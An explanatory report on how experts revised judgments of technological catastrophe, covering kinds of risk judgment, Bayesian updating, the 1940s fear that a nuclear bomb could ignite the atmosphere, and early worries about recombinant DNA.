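# How expert judgments of technological catastrophe were revised over time

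## What it means to revise a judgment of catastrophe

In the 1970s, the American microbiologist Roy Curtiss agreed to a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, which join DNA from different organisms. According to the National Library of Medicine, he later judged such experiments harmless when they involved K-12, a much-studied laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, and called on the US National Institutes of Health to ease its safety rules for them.

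This report is about how and why experts revise their judgments when they fear that a new technology could cause a worldwide catastrophe. In 1942 physicists working toward the first atomic bomb asked whether its heat could set fire to the air. Later scientists asked whether altered microbes could start an epidemic, whether smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could darken and chill the planet (nuclear winter), whether self-copying machines could consume the living world (grey goo), and whether a particle collider could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Further work changed the first answers, mostly toward reassurance, though nuclear winter remains in dispute. In contrast, further study made experts more worried about damage to the ozone layer, the high-altitude gas that screens out ultraviolet light, and about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules would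 be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Experts now disagree about whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and these earlier cases are among the few sources of evidence about how such disagreements develop.

### Four kinds of judgment

A *risk estimate* is a statement of how probable the catastrophe is. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, give the example of a 1 in 10 million chance each year of an asteroid impact that would wipe out humanity. This equals about 1 in 100,000 per century, and a reader who overlooks the change of period can think the estimate has been revised.

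A *risk bound* is an upper limit on a probability, which may lie anywhere below it. Sometimes an analyst supplies a lower limit as well. Rowe and Beard cite a 2012 analysis by Barrett and colleagues, who put the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. If the annual rate held steady for fifty years, the low end would mean a 1 in 2,000 chance of war and the high end a 97% chance. Rowe and Beard complain that policymakers and journalists tend to convert such limits into estimates by taking the middle of the range or one of its ends. Other readers conclude from a wide range that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk, which is a mistake here because an upper limit of 7% a year is itself a reason for alarm.

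*Conditional severity* is how bad the outcome would be if the triggering event happened. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, distinguish it from probability. They define the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, and their review of 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard covers only probability. Rowe and Beard object to ranking dangers by severity alone, as people sometimes do, because such a ranking ignores likelihood and cannot order extinction events, which are presumably all equally bad.

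The last kind of judgment is the *verbal verdict*, such as "negligible", "serious" or "harmless". Most experts who use such words don't attach numbers to them, but a few institutions do. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an outcome "very unlikely", it means a probability between 0 and 10%.

These distinctions matter because people use "the estimate fell" to describe all four. Suppose a panel reports twice, ten years apart, on the danger from a laboratory microbe.

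| Kind of judgment | First report | Second report | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | 5% chance of a global epidemic by 2100 | 1% chance by 2100 | The panel thinks the epidemic is a fifth as likely |
| Risk bound | No more than 1 in 1,000 | No more than 1 in 1 million | The panel can rule out more; its best guess may have been close to zero both times |
| Conditional severity | An escape would kill 100 million people | An escape would kill 1 million | An escape would do less harm; its likelihood may be the same as before |
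| Verbal verdict | "Serious" | "Negligible" | Any of the above, or the panel has grown more tolerant of the same risk |

Estimates of a catastrophe's likelihood and its severity can move in opposite directions. Better laboratory doors make a microbe less likely to escape, while a new study of the microbe may show that an escape would be worse than experts had thought.

Most of the judgments in the historical cases were expressed in words, and few included probabilities. The 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues to defer certain experiments, contains none. Its signatories said their concern was based on judgments of potential risk because there were few experimental data on the hazards. The numbers that do appear in the historical record often measure something other than probability, such as how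 many degrees the temperature would drop or how much faster a reaction would lose energy than produce it. Readers can therefore often tell whether an expert became more or less concerned, but not by how much.

Experts who give numerical estimates can still disagree widely. Beard and colleagues describe a dispute over whether research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous could start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby on one side and Fouchier on the other used the same simple model, in which someone catches the virus in a laboratory and the safeguards against its spread then fail. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. A gap of that size can be much larger than any revision either side is likely to make.

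Published probabilities also differ in how far they express a belief about the world. Rowe and Beard distinguish figures meant to predict an event, figures meant to rank one danger against another, and figures that mainly help different groups coordinate. A figure of the last kind may be little more than a placeholder that everyone can accept for the time being, so it would be a mistake to record its later replacement by a lower number as a change of mind.

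### Calibration

Probability can be defined as a frequency, measured by counting past events. A catastrophe that has never happened has no such frequency, so most people who study these dangers use the Bayesian interpretation, in which a probability is a degree of belief that a person updates as evidence comes in. The starting belief usually matters less as evidence accumulates. But evidence about unprecedented catastrophes is sparse, so the starting belief keeps a disproportionate influence, as Beard and colleagues point out.

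Degrees of belief are usually checked against the facts by their *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether one forecast was good. If someone gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and it does not occur, the forecast may have been excellent or terrible. Carl Sagan, whom Rowe and Beard quote, made the stronger point that nobody can test a theory about the end of the world more than once.

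The other kinds of judgment fit the standard less well. An upper bound of 10% is compatible with any rate from zero to one in ten, so only a higher rate of disasters could discredit it. A verdict of "serious" cannot be scored until its author says what range of probabilities the word covers. Calibration is a limited test even for risk estimates, because a forecaster who knows that one in ten fears of a certain type comes true can answer "10%" every time and be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which fears will come true.

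### Why small probabilities usually fall

Suppose a well-calibrated expert gives a fear a probability of 10%, and research is about to settle the question completely. Nine times in ten the research will show that there is no danger, and the probability will go to 0%. One time in ten it will show that the danger is real, and the probability will go to 100%. The average of the later probabilities is

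0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% = 10%,

which is where the expert started. The expected revision is zero, although the most common revision, by nine to one, is downward. With a fear at 1 in 1,000, research that settled the matter would lower the probability 999 times in 1,000.

Research seldom settles a question completely, but the same arithmetic applies to partial answers. If a study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result that would lower the estimate from 10% to 5%, then the alarming result, which has a 20% chance, must raise it to 30%, since 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The more likely the reassuring result is, the less it lowers the estimate relative to how much an alarming result would raise it.

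Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, work through a case that runs the other way, with a small rise likely and a large fall unlikely. In terms of a coin, an analyst starts with even odds between two hypotheses: the coin is fair, or it has some unknown bias, with every value equally plausible. Five heads in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis from 50% to 84%. A sixth head, which now has an 80% chance, would raise it to about 90%, and a tail, which has a 20% chance, would cut it to about 60%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is again 84%. It is the same whether the analyst looks ahead one toss or 100 billion.

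The idea is old. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale, and Joseph Doob compared learning from nature to playing a fair game against it. Bruno de Finetti and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed versions of the idea. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* states it as a requirement that present beliefs match one's best estimate of one's later beliefs. An expert who expects the next decade of research to bring the probability down to 4% on average contradicts herself by saying 10% today. But an expert can consistently say 10% and add that research will *probably* be reassuring, because the 10% already takes that probable reassurance into account.

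Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a further test, of how much beliefs move. They measure movement by adding up the squares of successive changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected drop in uncertainty. In the opening example, uncertainty falls from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to zero, and the expected movement is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², which is also 0.09. An expert who goes from 10% up to 50% and back to 10% has moved by 0.32 and is exactly as uncertain as before. Misleading evidence can cause even someone who updates correctly to do this once, but an expert who does it habitually is overreacting to news.

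The zero-expected-revision property applies only if, as Metodiev and colleagues specify, the forecaster has already laid out all the hypotheses and given each a probability. A scientist who later thinks of a new mechanism for disaster had not met that condition. The property also concerns one person's expectations about her own beliefs, not the published record of a profession. The scientists who first publish a fear are likely to be those who consider it most probable, so an onlooker may reasonably expect the published view to soften as their colleagues publish their own views, even if all of them reason well.

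The property does not apply to upper bounds on risk. A bound normally only tightens as people do more work, so it can fall repeatedly without anyone changing their best guess. It can jump upward, though, if the argument behind it turns out to be wrong. All of this affects how much we can learn from a history of mostly reassuring revisions about the next fear, including fears about AI, because calibrated experts who assigned small probabilities to catastrophe would produce roughly such a history.

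### What can cause a revision

Experts may revise a judgment because they have new evidence from an experiment or observation, build a better model of facts they already knew, or find a mistake in the earlier work. The technology or scenario may also change, so that the later judgment concerns something different, such as a weakened microbe instead of a robust one, or a smaller war. The judgment itself can cause this change, since people who take a threat seriously do more to prevent it, as Beard and colleagues note. A safe operating record may also prompt a revision, although it is weaker evidence than people tend to suppose. A thousand similar experiments without an accident justify, at the usual 95% confidence, an upper bound of roughly 3 in 1,000 on the chance of an accident per experiment, which is not very reassuring if the accident would be worldwide. Interests or politics may also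 cause a revision, since researchers want to continue their research, campaigners want attention, and almost everyone wants to seem sensible. Martin Hellman, who estimated the chance of nuclear war from a sequence of events like the Cuban missile crisis, was open about selecting his evidence so as not to look "alarmist", according to Beard and colleagues. Several of these causes usually operate together, and experts who change their minds are not always the best judges of which ones mattered.

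### How the cases were selected

In each of the seven historical cases, scientists asked whether a technology could cause worldwide harm, then changed their answer as research accumulated. The set includes ozone depletion and mirror bacteria because a list of famous fears that later research revised would otherwise consist mostly of reassuring revisions. The cases are useful for studying how revisions happen, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often fears of catastrophe come true, because the false alarms people remember are not a random sample of such fears.

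Storytelling causes some of the distortion. People retell the story of physicists who worried that they might ignite the atmosphere, but they forget worries that a committee settled in an afternoon. False reassurances tend to be discussed separately from false alarms. In his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the recombinant DNA controversy, the ethicist LeRoy Walters compares the biologists' warnings with two assurances that the public should not have been given: that the blood supply was clean in the early years of AIDS, and that beef was safe to eat while evidence mounted that mad cow disease was reaching people. He also thinks the biologists were right to speak up, since they had no firm basis in 1973 or 1975 for estimating the harm. An alarm can prove false without having been a mistake. It can also look false because people heeded it and prevented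 the disaster.

The hardest distortion to correct is *observation selection*. No one would survive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so every fear of extinction in the historical record is one that did not come true, whatever the odds were at the time. Beard and colleagues note that most attempts to quantify these dangers ignore this effect. They discuss a partial remedy from Gordon Woo, who argues that analysts should sometimes study near misses alongside actual events, because a short record tends to underrepresent very rare disasters.

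## Atmospheric ignition: could a nuclear bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. The United States did not yet have a laboratory for building one, and its scientists had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber.

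The bomb the Berkeley group had in mind would work by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. The group also discussed fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Fusion in a bomb would need enormous temperatures. *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion* (Chadwick and Reed, 2024) traces the idea of a fusion weapon to the autumn of 1941, when Enrico Fermi suggested to Teller that a fission bomb could supply the heat. The Berkeley group hoped to use that heat to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

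Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei fused, they would release energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen hot enough to fuse too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

### From Berkeley to Trinity

Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's Chicago laboratory and was on vacation at a lake in Michigan. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, place the trip in the summer of 1942. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, dates it to July 1943 and says Oppenheimer set out from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the bomb was then being developed. The earlier date fits Bethe's memory better. Compton later wrote that he and Oppenheimer agreed that experiments were needed to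 confirm that no runaway reaction could happen. Work on the bomb continued in the meantime.

Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, had already done his own calculation by the time Oppenheimer returned. He called the idea "absolute nonsense" in a 1991 interview, which Horgan prints in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He remembered finding it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would penetrate each other and react, and he thought this argument quickly convinced both Teller and Oppenheimer. In an earlier interview, which Ball quotes, Bethe said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work.

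The largest change of mind in this case took a few weeks at most and came from theory alone. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke conclude that the physicists therefore could not yet call ignition impossible. Bethe was also speaking decades later, after he had turned out to be right. Teller sounded less sure of the wartime position when he wrote to Fermi in October 1945. He saw not the remotest possibility that even a hydrogen bomb would ignite the air, but he thought the risk had been greater at the first atomic test because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

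At Los Alamos, Teller had assigned the problem to Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own. Shortly before the first test, code-named Trinity, on July 16, 1945, Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project, thought for an instant that the air had caught fire, because the white flash of the explosion lasted longer than he expected.

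German leaders considered a similar question in 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission chain reaction might continue without end, and got no clear answer. According to Speer, Hitler was displeased by the possibility that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. Ball doubts that this affected German policy, since the physicists had already concluded that they could not finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

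### The energy balance in LA-602

The fullest account of the physics is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a secret Los Alamos report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, a year after Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke say it was declassified in 1979, while Ball says 1973. The difference matters a little because a public argument about ignition broke out between those dates.

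The argument in LA-602 compares the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose. It runs as follows.

1. **Fusion.** Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so two nitrogen-14 nuclei must collide very hard to react. When they do, the most energetic likely outcome is a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), with 17.7 million electron volts (MeV) of energy. Burning a molecule of ordinary fuel releases a few electron volts.
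2. **Heating.** The fragments strike other nuclei and share their energy with them. This keeps the nuclei hot.
3. **Transfer to electrons.** At these temperatures the electrons have come loose from their atoms. The nuclei pass energy to them too, but more slowly, because electrons are so much lighter.
4. **Loss.** Nuclei deflect the electrons, which then give off X-rays. Air at these temperatures is nearly transparent to X-rays, so they escape and carry the energy away.

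The fire can spread only if the reaction produces energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski and his colleagues called the ratio of energy loss to energy production the *safety factor*. If this factor is above 1, the reaction dies out.

They calculated production from the number of collisions. For each nitrogen nucleus,

energy produced per second = ½ × *N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × 17.7 MeV.

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. The *cross section*, *σ*, is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, and *v* is their relative speed. The brackets mean an average over the speeds found at a given temperature. The formula includes the half because each reaction uses up two nuclei. If *σ* is a constant 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters), production is 0.42√*T* MeV per microsecond, where *T* is the temperature in MeV.

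At the temperatures a real bomb produces in air, very few nitrogen nuclei overcome their mutual repulsion and react, so the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, is huge. It falls as the temperature rises because more nuclei react. The lowest value in "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" is about 1.6, just above a temperature of 10 MeV. By the formula, reactions there would produce about 1.3 MeV per nucleus each microsecond, while the air would lose about 2.1 MeV.

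Ten MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the center of the Sun. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air around a nuclear explosion at a few million degrees.

A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 meters through air, so a smaller hot region would leak its energy into the cold air outside. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1,500 metric tons of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* estimated that at most 1% would. Trinity released about 20 kilotons, the energy from fissioning roughly a kilogram of plutonium, so it fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

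This volume requirement gives less protection against another reaction, which Bethe remembered Teller describing, in which two nitrogen nuclei become oxygen and carbon. Those heavier fragments stop within about 7 meters, so the hot sphere could have about one five-hundredth the volume. But the reaction releases less energy, which raises the safety factor.

### Pessimism and doubt in the same report

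The margin of 1.6 is more reassuring than it sounds because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, although many would release less. They set the cross section at 2 barns, the full geometric size of the nuclei, as if every direct hit caused a reaction. They assumed that all the energy went first to the nuclei, where it would do the most to keep the fire going, and they left out several other energy losses because they could not calculate them reliably.

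They also considered whether other reactions could add much. Heat over the ocean would raise steam, which contains hydrogen, but hydrogen nuclei present a smaller target to nitrogen. The fragments of one fusion might react with fresh nitrogen, but measurements with neutrons had shown peak cross sections of only about an eighth of a barn.

The 1.6 figure leaves out Compton scattering, the process that helps most to prevent a spreading fire. In Compton scattering, a particle of light collides with an electron. When the electrons are extremely hot, the light usually gains energy and the electrons lose it. X-rays escape a small fireball before this happens much, but in a larger one they meet more electrons on the way out and cool the gas further, so the cooling would strengthen as the fire spread. The authors expected this effect to become important once the burning front had traveled about 100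 meters, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

Wiescher and Langanke take the report's abstract to mean that larger bombs might still be dangerous, and they quote its remark that only weapons far beyond those under consideration could reach the necessary temperature. But in a passage reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the abstract also says that Compton scattering would provide "a further safety factor" even for bombs of more than 1,000 cubic meters.

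The paper also answers the objection that a fireball might become large enough to trap its own X-rays. To stay at such a temperature, the fireball would have to fill with radiation, which would take many orders of magnitude more energy than the nitrogen could supply.

The paper's last page is surprisingly cautious. The abstract calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but the conclusion calls it only "unreasonable to expect". The paper leaves open a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way than the one it modeled. It warns that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It also calls further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

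They had good reason to want experiments. During the war, physicists had measured the fusion of deuterium with tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, and found it far easier than expected. Chadwick and Reed give its cross section as roughly 100 times that of deuterium with deuterium, and say that nobody in 1942 had a theoretical basis for predicting such a large value. A similar error in the nitrogen cross section would have eliminated a margin of 1.6, though heating the air to 100 billion degrees would have been no easier.

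### How later work narrowed the doubt

While Konopinski and his colleagues were still working on their report, the US Navy was preparing an underwater atomic bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize that year for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that he worried such a bomb might start fusion in the water. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what may happen far beyond existing experience, and that the case for running even a slight risk of so great a disaster looked weak to an outsider. He also feared that if the public later learned that physicists had relied on a flimsy argument, the reaction might end scientific freedom.

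Bridgman's letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, but no one has shown that it changed the plans. Bethe published an article that month on whether air or water could explode. The underwater test went ahead in July, about three weeks before the date on LA-602. Bridgman's letter could have prompted the report, given the timing, but the report was finished too late to inform the test.

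David Hawkins, the project's official historian, was more confident in 1947, writing that "science and common sense" ruled out ignition. He also argued that matter throughout the observable universe is generally stable. This is a *natural-analogue argument*, which infers safety from what nature has already done many times without disaster. Exploding stars were an exception to this stability. Hawkins noted that astronomers knew almost nothing about them, though most believed that gravity supplied their energy.

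In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used an accelerator built for the purpose to measure how readily nitrogen fuses with nitrogen, oxygen with oxygen, and so on, as Wiescher and Langanke describe. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist who worked on the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly what they were for. The results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Later work suggests a maximum cross-section of about 1 barn, half the value in LA-602, which would roughly double the lowest safety factor.

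Weapons designers were meanwhile learning how hard it is to start fusion on purpose. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the group had thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily. It turned out to be very difficult, although deuterium nuclei repel each other far less than nitrogen nuclei do. Since experts struggle to start fusion even in the best available fuel, a bomb is unlikely to start it by accident in air, which is a much worse fuel.

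Hydrogen bombs released up to a thousand times the energy of the early fission bombs, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded one of 50 megatons over the Arctic. Wiescher and Langanke say that concern about ignition lasted throughout the test program, whereas Bethe thought Konopinski had settled the matter during the war. They treat the Soviet explosion as experimental proof that bombs do not reach the conditions needed for ignition. It is proof for bombs up to that size, but survival is weaker evidence that the tests were safe all along, because nobody would be alive to assess the risk if one had ignited the atmosphere. The Oak Ridge measurements do not have this problem, since they could have revealed a danger without killing anyone.

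The public dispute began in November 1975, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He revived the fear of ignition and wanted someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe replied the next year that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. He wrote that there were many excellent reasons against nuclear war and no need to add one that wasn't true.

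Dudley seems to have got his computer study anyway. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, Weaver and Wood (1979) asked what would have to be true for a nuclear fire to spread indefinitely. They considered both the case where matter and radiation reach similar temperatures and the case, closer to LA-602, where matter stays much hotter. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a fire "under any circumstances".

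They also worked out how different the Earth would have to be for a bomb to ignite the ocean. About one in 6,000 hydrogen atoms in seawater is deuterium. If the proportion were one in 300, twenty times the actual figure, a bomb of about 20 million megatons could do it. That is 400,000 times the energy of the 1961 Soviet test. The asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs released several times more energy than that, but seawater contains too little deuterium to ignite. This calculation is more useful reassurance than a bare verdict of "impossible", because readers can see how far reality is from the danger and which facts would have to be wrong.

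### Compton's "three in a million"

None of these studies gives a probability. The figure usually cited, three in a million, comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, based on her interview with Compton. She reported him as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly below that.

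Even the figure varies between retellings. Nautilus and Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) give three in a million, while Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a number. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss, and a safety factor of 1.6 cannot be turned into a chance of disaster. If the model is right and the inputs really are the worst possible, the chance is zero, but if the model is wrong, the safety factor cannot be used to predict what would happen. A probability would have to come mainly from a judgment about how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake, and they recorded no such judgment.

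In 2000 Kent asked Bethe, through an intermediary, about Compton's figure. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Earlier, in his reply to Dudley, Bethe had blamed Buck, who he said had completely misunderstood Compton. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations, so the worry had stayed in Compton's mind. These explanations are not fully consistent, but in all of them the figure was not based on a calculation. Ball has doubts about Buck's interview with Compton, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

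Kent nevertheless thinks that Compton probably did say it. Compton could easily have corrected a published claim that he had gambled with the survival of humanity, and as far as Kent knows he never tried. His silence is modest evidence, especially since the article appeared in a Sunday supplement. If Kent is right, the figure shows roughly how large a risk Compton was prepared to accept in a war against Germany, though not how large the risk was. With a world population of about 2.3 billion in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

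Kent also points out that Compton's figure, as Buck reported it, is an estimate of the risk and not just a bound, so it contradicts Bethe's view that the chance was zero. Another reason to doubt the figure is that it falls so neatly just under the limit. It has nonetheless stayed in circulation, and a "Compton constant" proposed for artificial intelligence is named after it.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini. Its designers expected a yield of 5 or 6 megatons according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, or 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The bomb produced 15 megatons, still the most of any American test. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The resulting outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned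 nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

For decades physicists and historians had a simple explanation for the bomb's unexpectedly high yield. The bomb used a new solid fuel made of deuterium and lithium. Neutrons turn lithium-6, the rarer natural form of lithium, into tritium, which then fuses with the deuterium. The designers supposedly thought the more common lithium-7 would do almost nothing, but fast neutrons make tritium from it too. The extra tritium caused more fusion, which more than doubled the yield.

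Some of the history fits this account. On the day of the test, a physics journal published one of the first papers on these lithium reactions, which estimated the cross section for one way of making tritium from lithium-7 at 50 thousandths of a barn. By July, Los Alamos had raised its own estimate to 325 thousandths, close to the modern value.

But Bates and Chadwick (2024), both at Los Alamos, call the explanation "false" in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. When they and their colleagues simulated Bravo with the laboratory's modern computer codes, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. At their request, a colleague at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, checked this with Livermore's codes and got similar results. The designers did treat lithium-7 crudely, but that was not why they were wrong by a factor of two.

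Bates and Chadwick suspect other weaknesses in the calculations, perhaps in the equations that describe how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat. Few surviving documents show how the designers explained the discrepancy at the time, and the real reason may never be known. Their article reports the simulation results but not the details, so outsiders have to take some of this on trust. Still, two laboratories with the best tools for such simulations agree, and the older explanation rests largely on people's memories and the timing of the lithium measurements.

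The same laboratory got one thermonuclear question right and another badly wrong within about a decade. To rule out ignition, physicists only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so they could choose the most dangerous plausible value for every uncertain input and check whether the conclusion still held. Bravo's designers had to predict a yield, which meant getting many interacting processes about right. Pessimistic assumptions about each process would have given them a worst case instead of a forecast. If the safety factor of 1.6 against ignition had also been a best guess, an error as large as the one in Bravo's predicted yield would have been enough to erase it.

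The argument against ignition also had several supports. Even if nitrogen had fused more readily than anyone assumed, no bomb could have heated enough air to the temperature at which the safety margin was thin, and Compton scattering would have cooled a larger fire. But these supports were not wholly independent, since the same few people worked them out from the same physics, and an effect that none of them had imagined could have invalidated them all. Bridgman raised this objection, and LA-602 concedes part of it on its last page.

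Bravo is some indication of how much weight that concession deserves. Its designers had already exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952, yet they missed something that doubled Bravo's yield. If Bates and Chadwick are right, the designers' successors then spent seventy years believing the wrong explanation for the extra yield.

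## Recombinant DNA: from moratorium to routine work

The physicists of 1942 could check their fear by calculation because they knew roughly how nuclei and light behave. The biologists who learned to join DNA from different species thirty years later had no comparable theory. Nobody could calculate what a gut bacterium would do with a gene from a toad or a tumor virus, and the biologists were afraid to do the experiments most likely to answer the question.

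### How gene splicing works

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. Bacteria keep most of their genes in a chromosome, but many also carry *plasmids*, small loops of DNA that can pass from one bacterium to another. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the basic experiment. Researchers take plasmids out of bacteria and cut the loops open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points. They cut DNA from another organism in the same way and mix the two. Some of the loops close again around a piece of foreign DNA. The researchers put these loops back into bacteria, and whenever a bacterium divides, each daughter cell gets a copy.

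Joining DNA from different sources became easy in 1972, when Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis at Stanford University found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. Within months, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used the enzyme to join two plasmids, each of which protected bacteria against a different antibiotic, and put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut.

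The inserted DNA usually amounts to one gene or less, while the bacterium has thousands of its own. Talbot points out that nobody was making cells that were half bacterium and half frog. But one gene can be enough to let a bacterium make a toxin or resist a drug.

### The first fears

The first alarm about recombinant DNA came in 1971, before the method was easy, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus, and eventually to put the combination into *E. coli*. According to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, SV40 seemed harmless in monkeys, but it caused tumors in mice and hamsters and made human cells in test tubes cancerous. If the altered bacteria escaped and settled in someone's intestine, they might expose that person to tumor-virus genes for life and might spread to other people.

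Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object. Pollack later called the state of the field a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted other colleagues and by the fall had postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

Some evidence about SV40 in humans already existed by accident, because manufacturers had grown early polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells and some batches contained the virus. When about 100 scientists met in January 1973 to discuss tumor viruses, the available information on several million vaccinated people suggested no change in the rate or type of cancer. The participants also found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), remembered feeling less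 concerned afterward. The lack of proof was weaker reassurance than it seemed, because later research established that several viruses do cause human cancers, though SV40 is not clearly among them.

That meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and did not cover gene splicing. The new method came up in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings in New England, where Boyer described his work with Cohen. The next morning the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote in July that scientists could now make hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", and that some might endanger laboratory workers and the public. Berg welcomed their request for a study committee but thought the wording implied too much, since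 in his view nobody yet knew whether the work was hazardous.

The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee, which met for one day in April 1974. In July, eleven scientists signed the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues everywhere to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 experiments would give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked it. Type 2 experiments would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to plasmids or other viruses that could copy themselves.

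The signatories were mainly concerned that altered DNA might spread. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. An altered plasmid might therefore move from a laboratory strain into a hardier one and then into people, animals or plants. Resistance genes could make infections untreatable, toxin genes could make a harmless microbe dangerous, and viral genes could perhaps raise cancer rates. The letter also urged scientists to think carefully before cloning (copying in bacteria) any animal DNA, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumor viruses.

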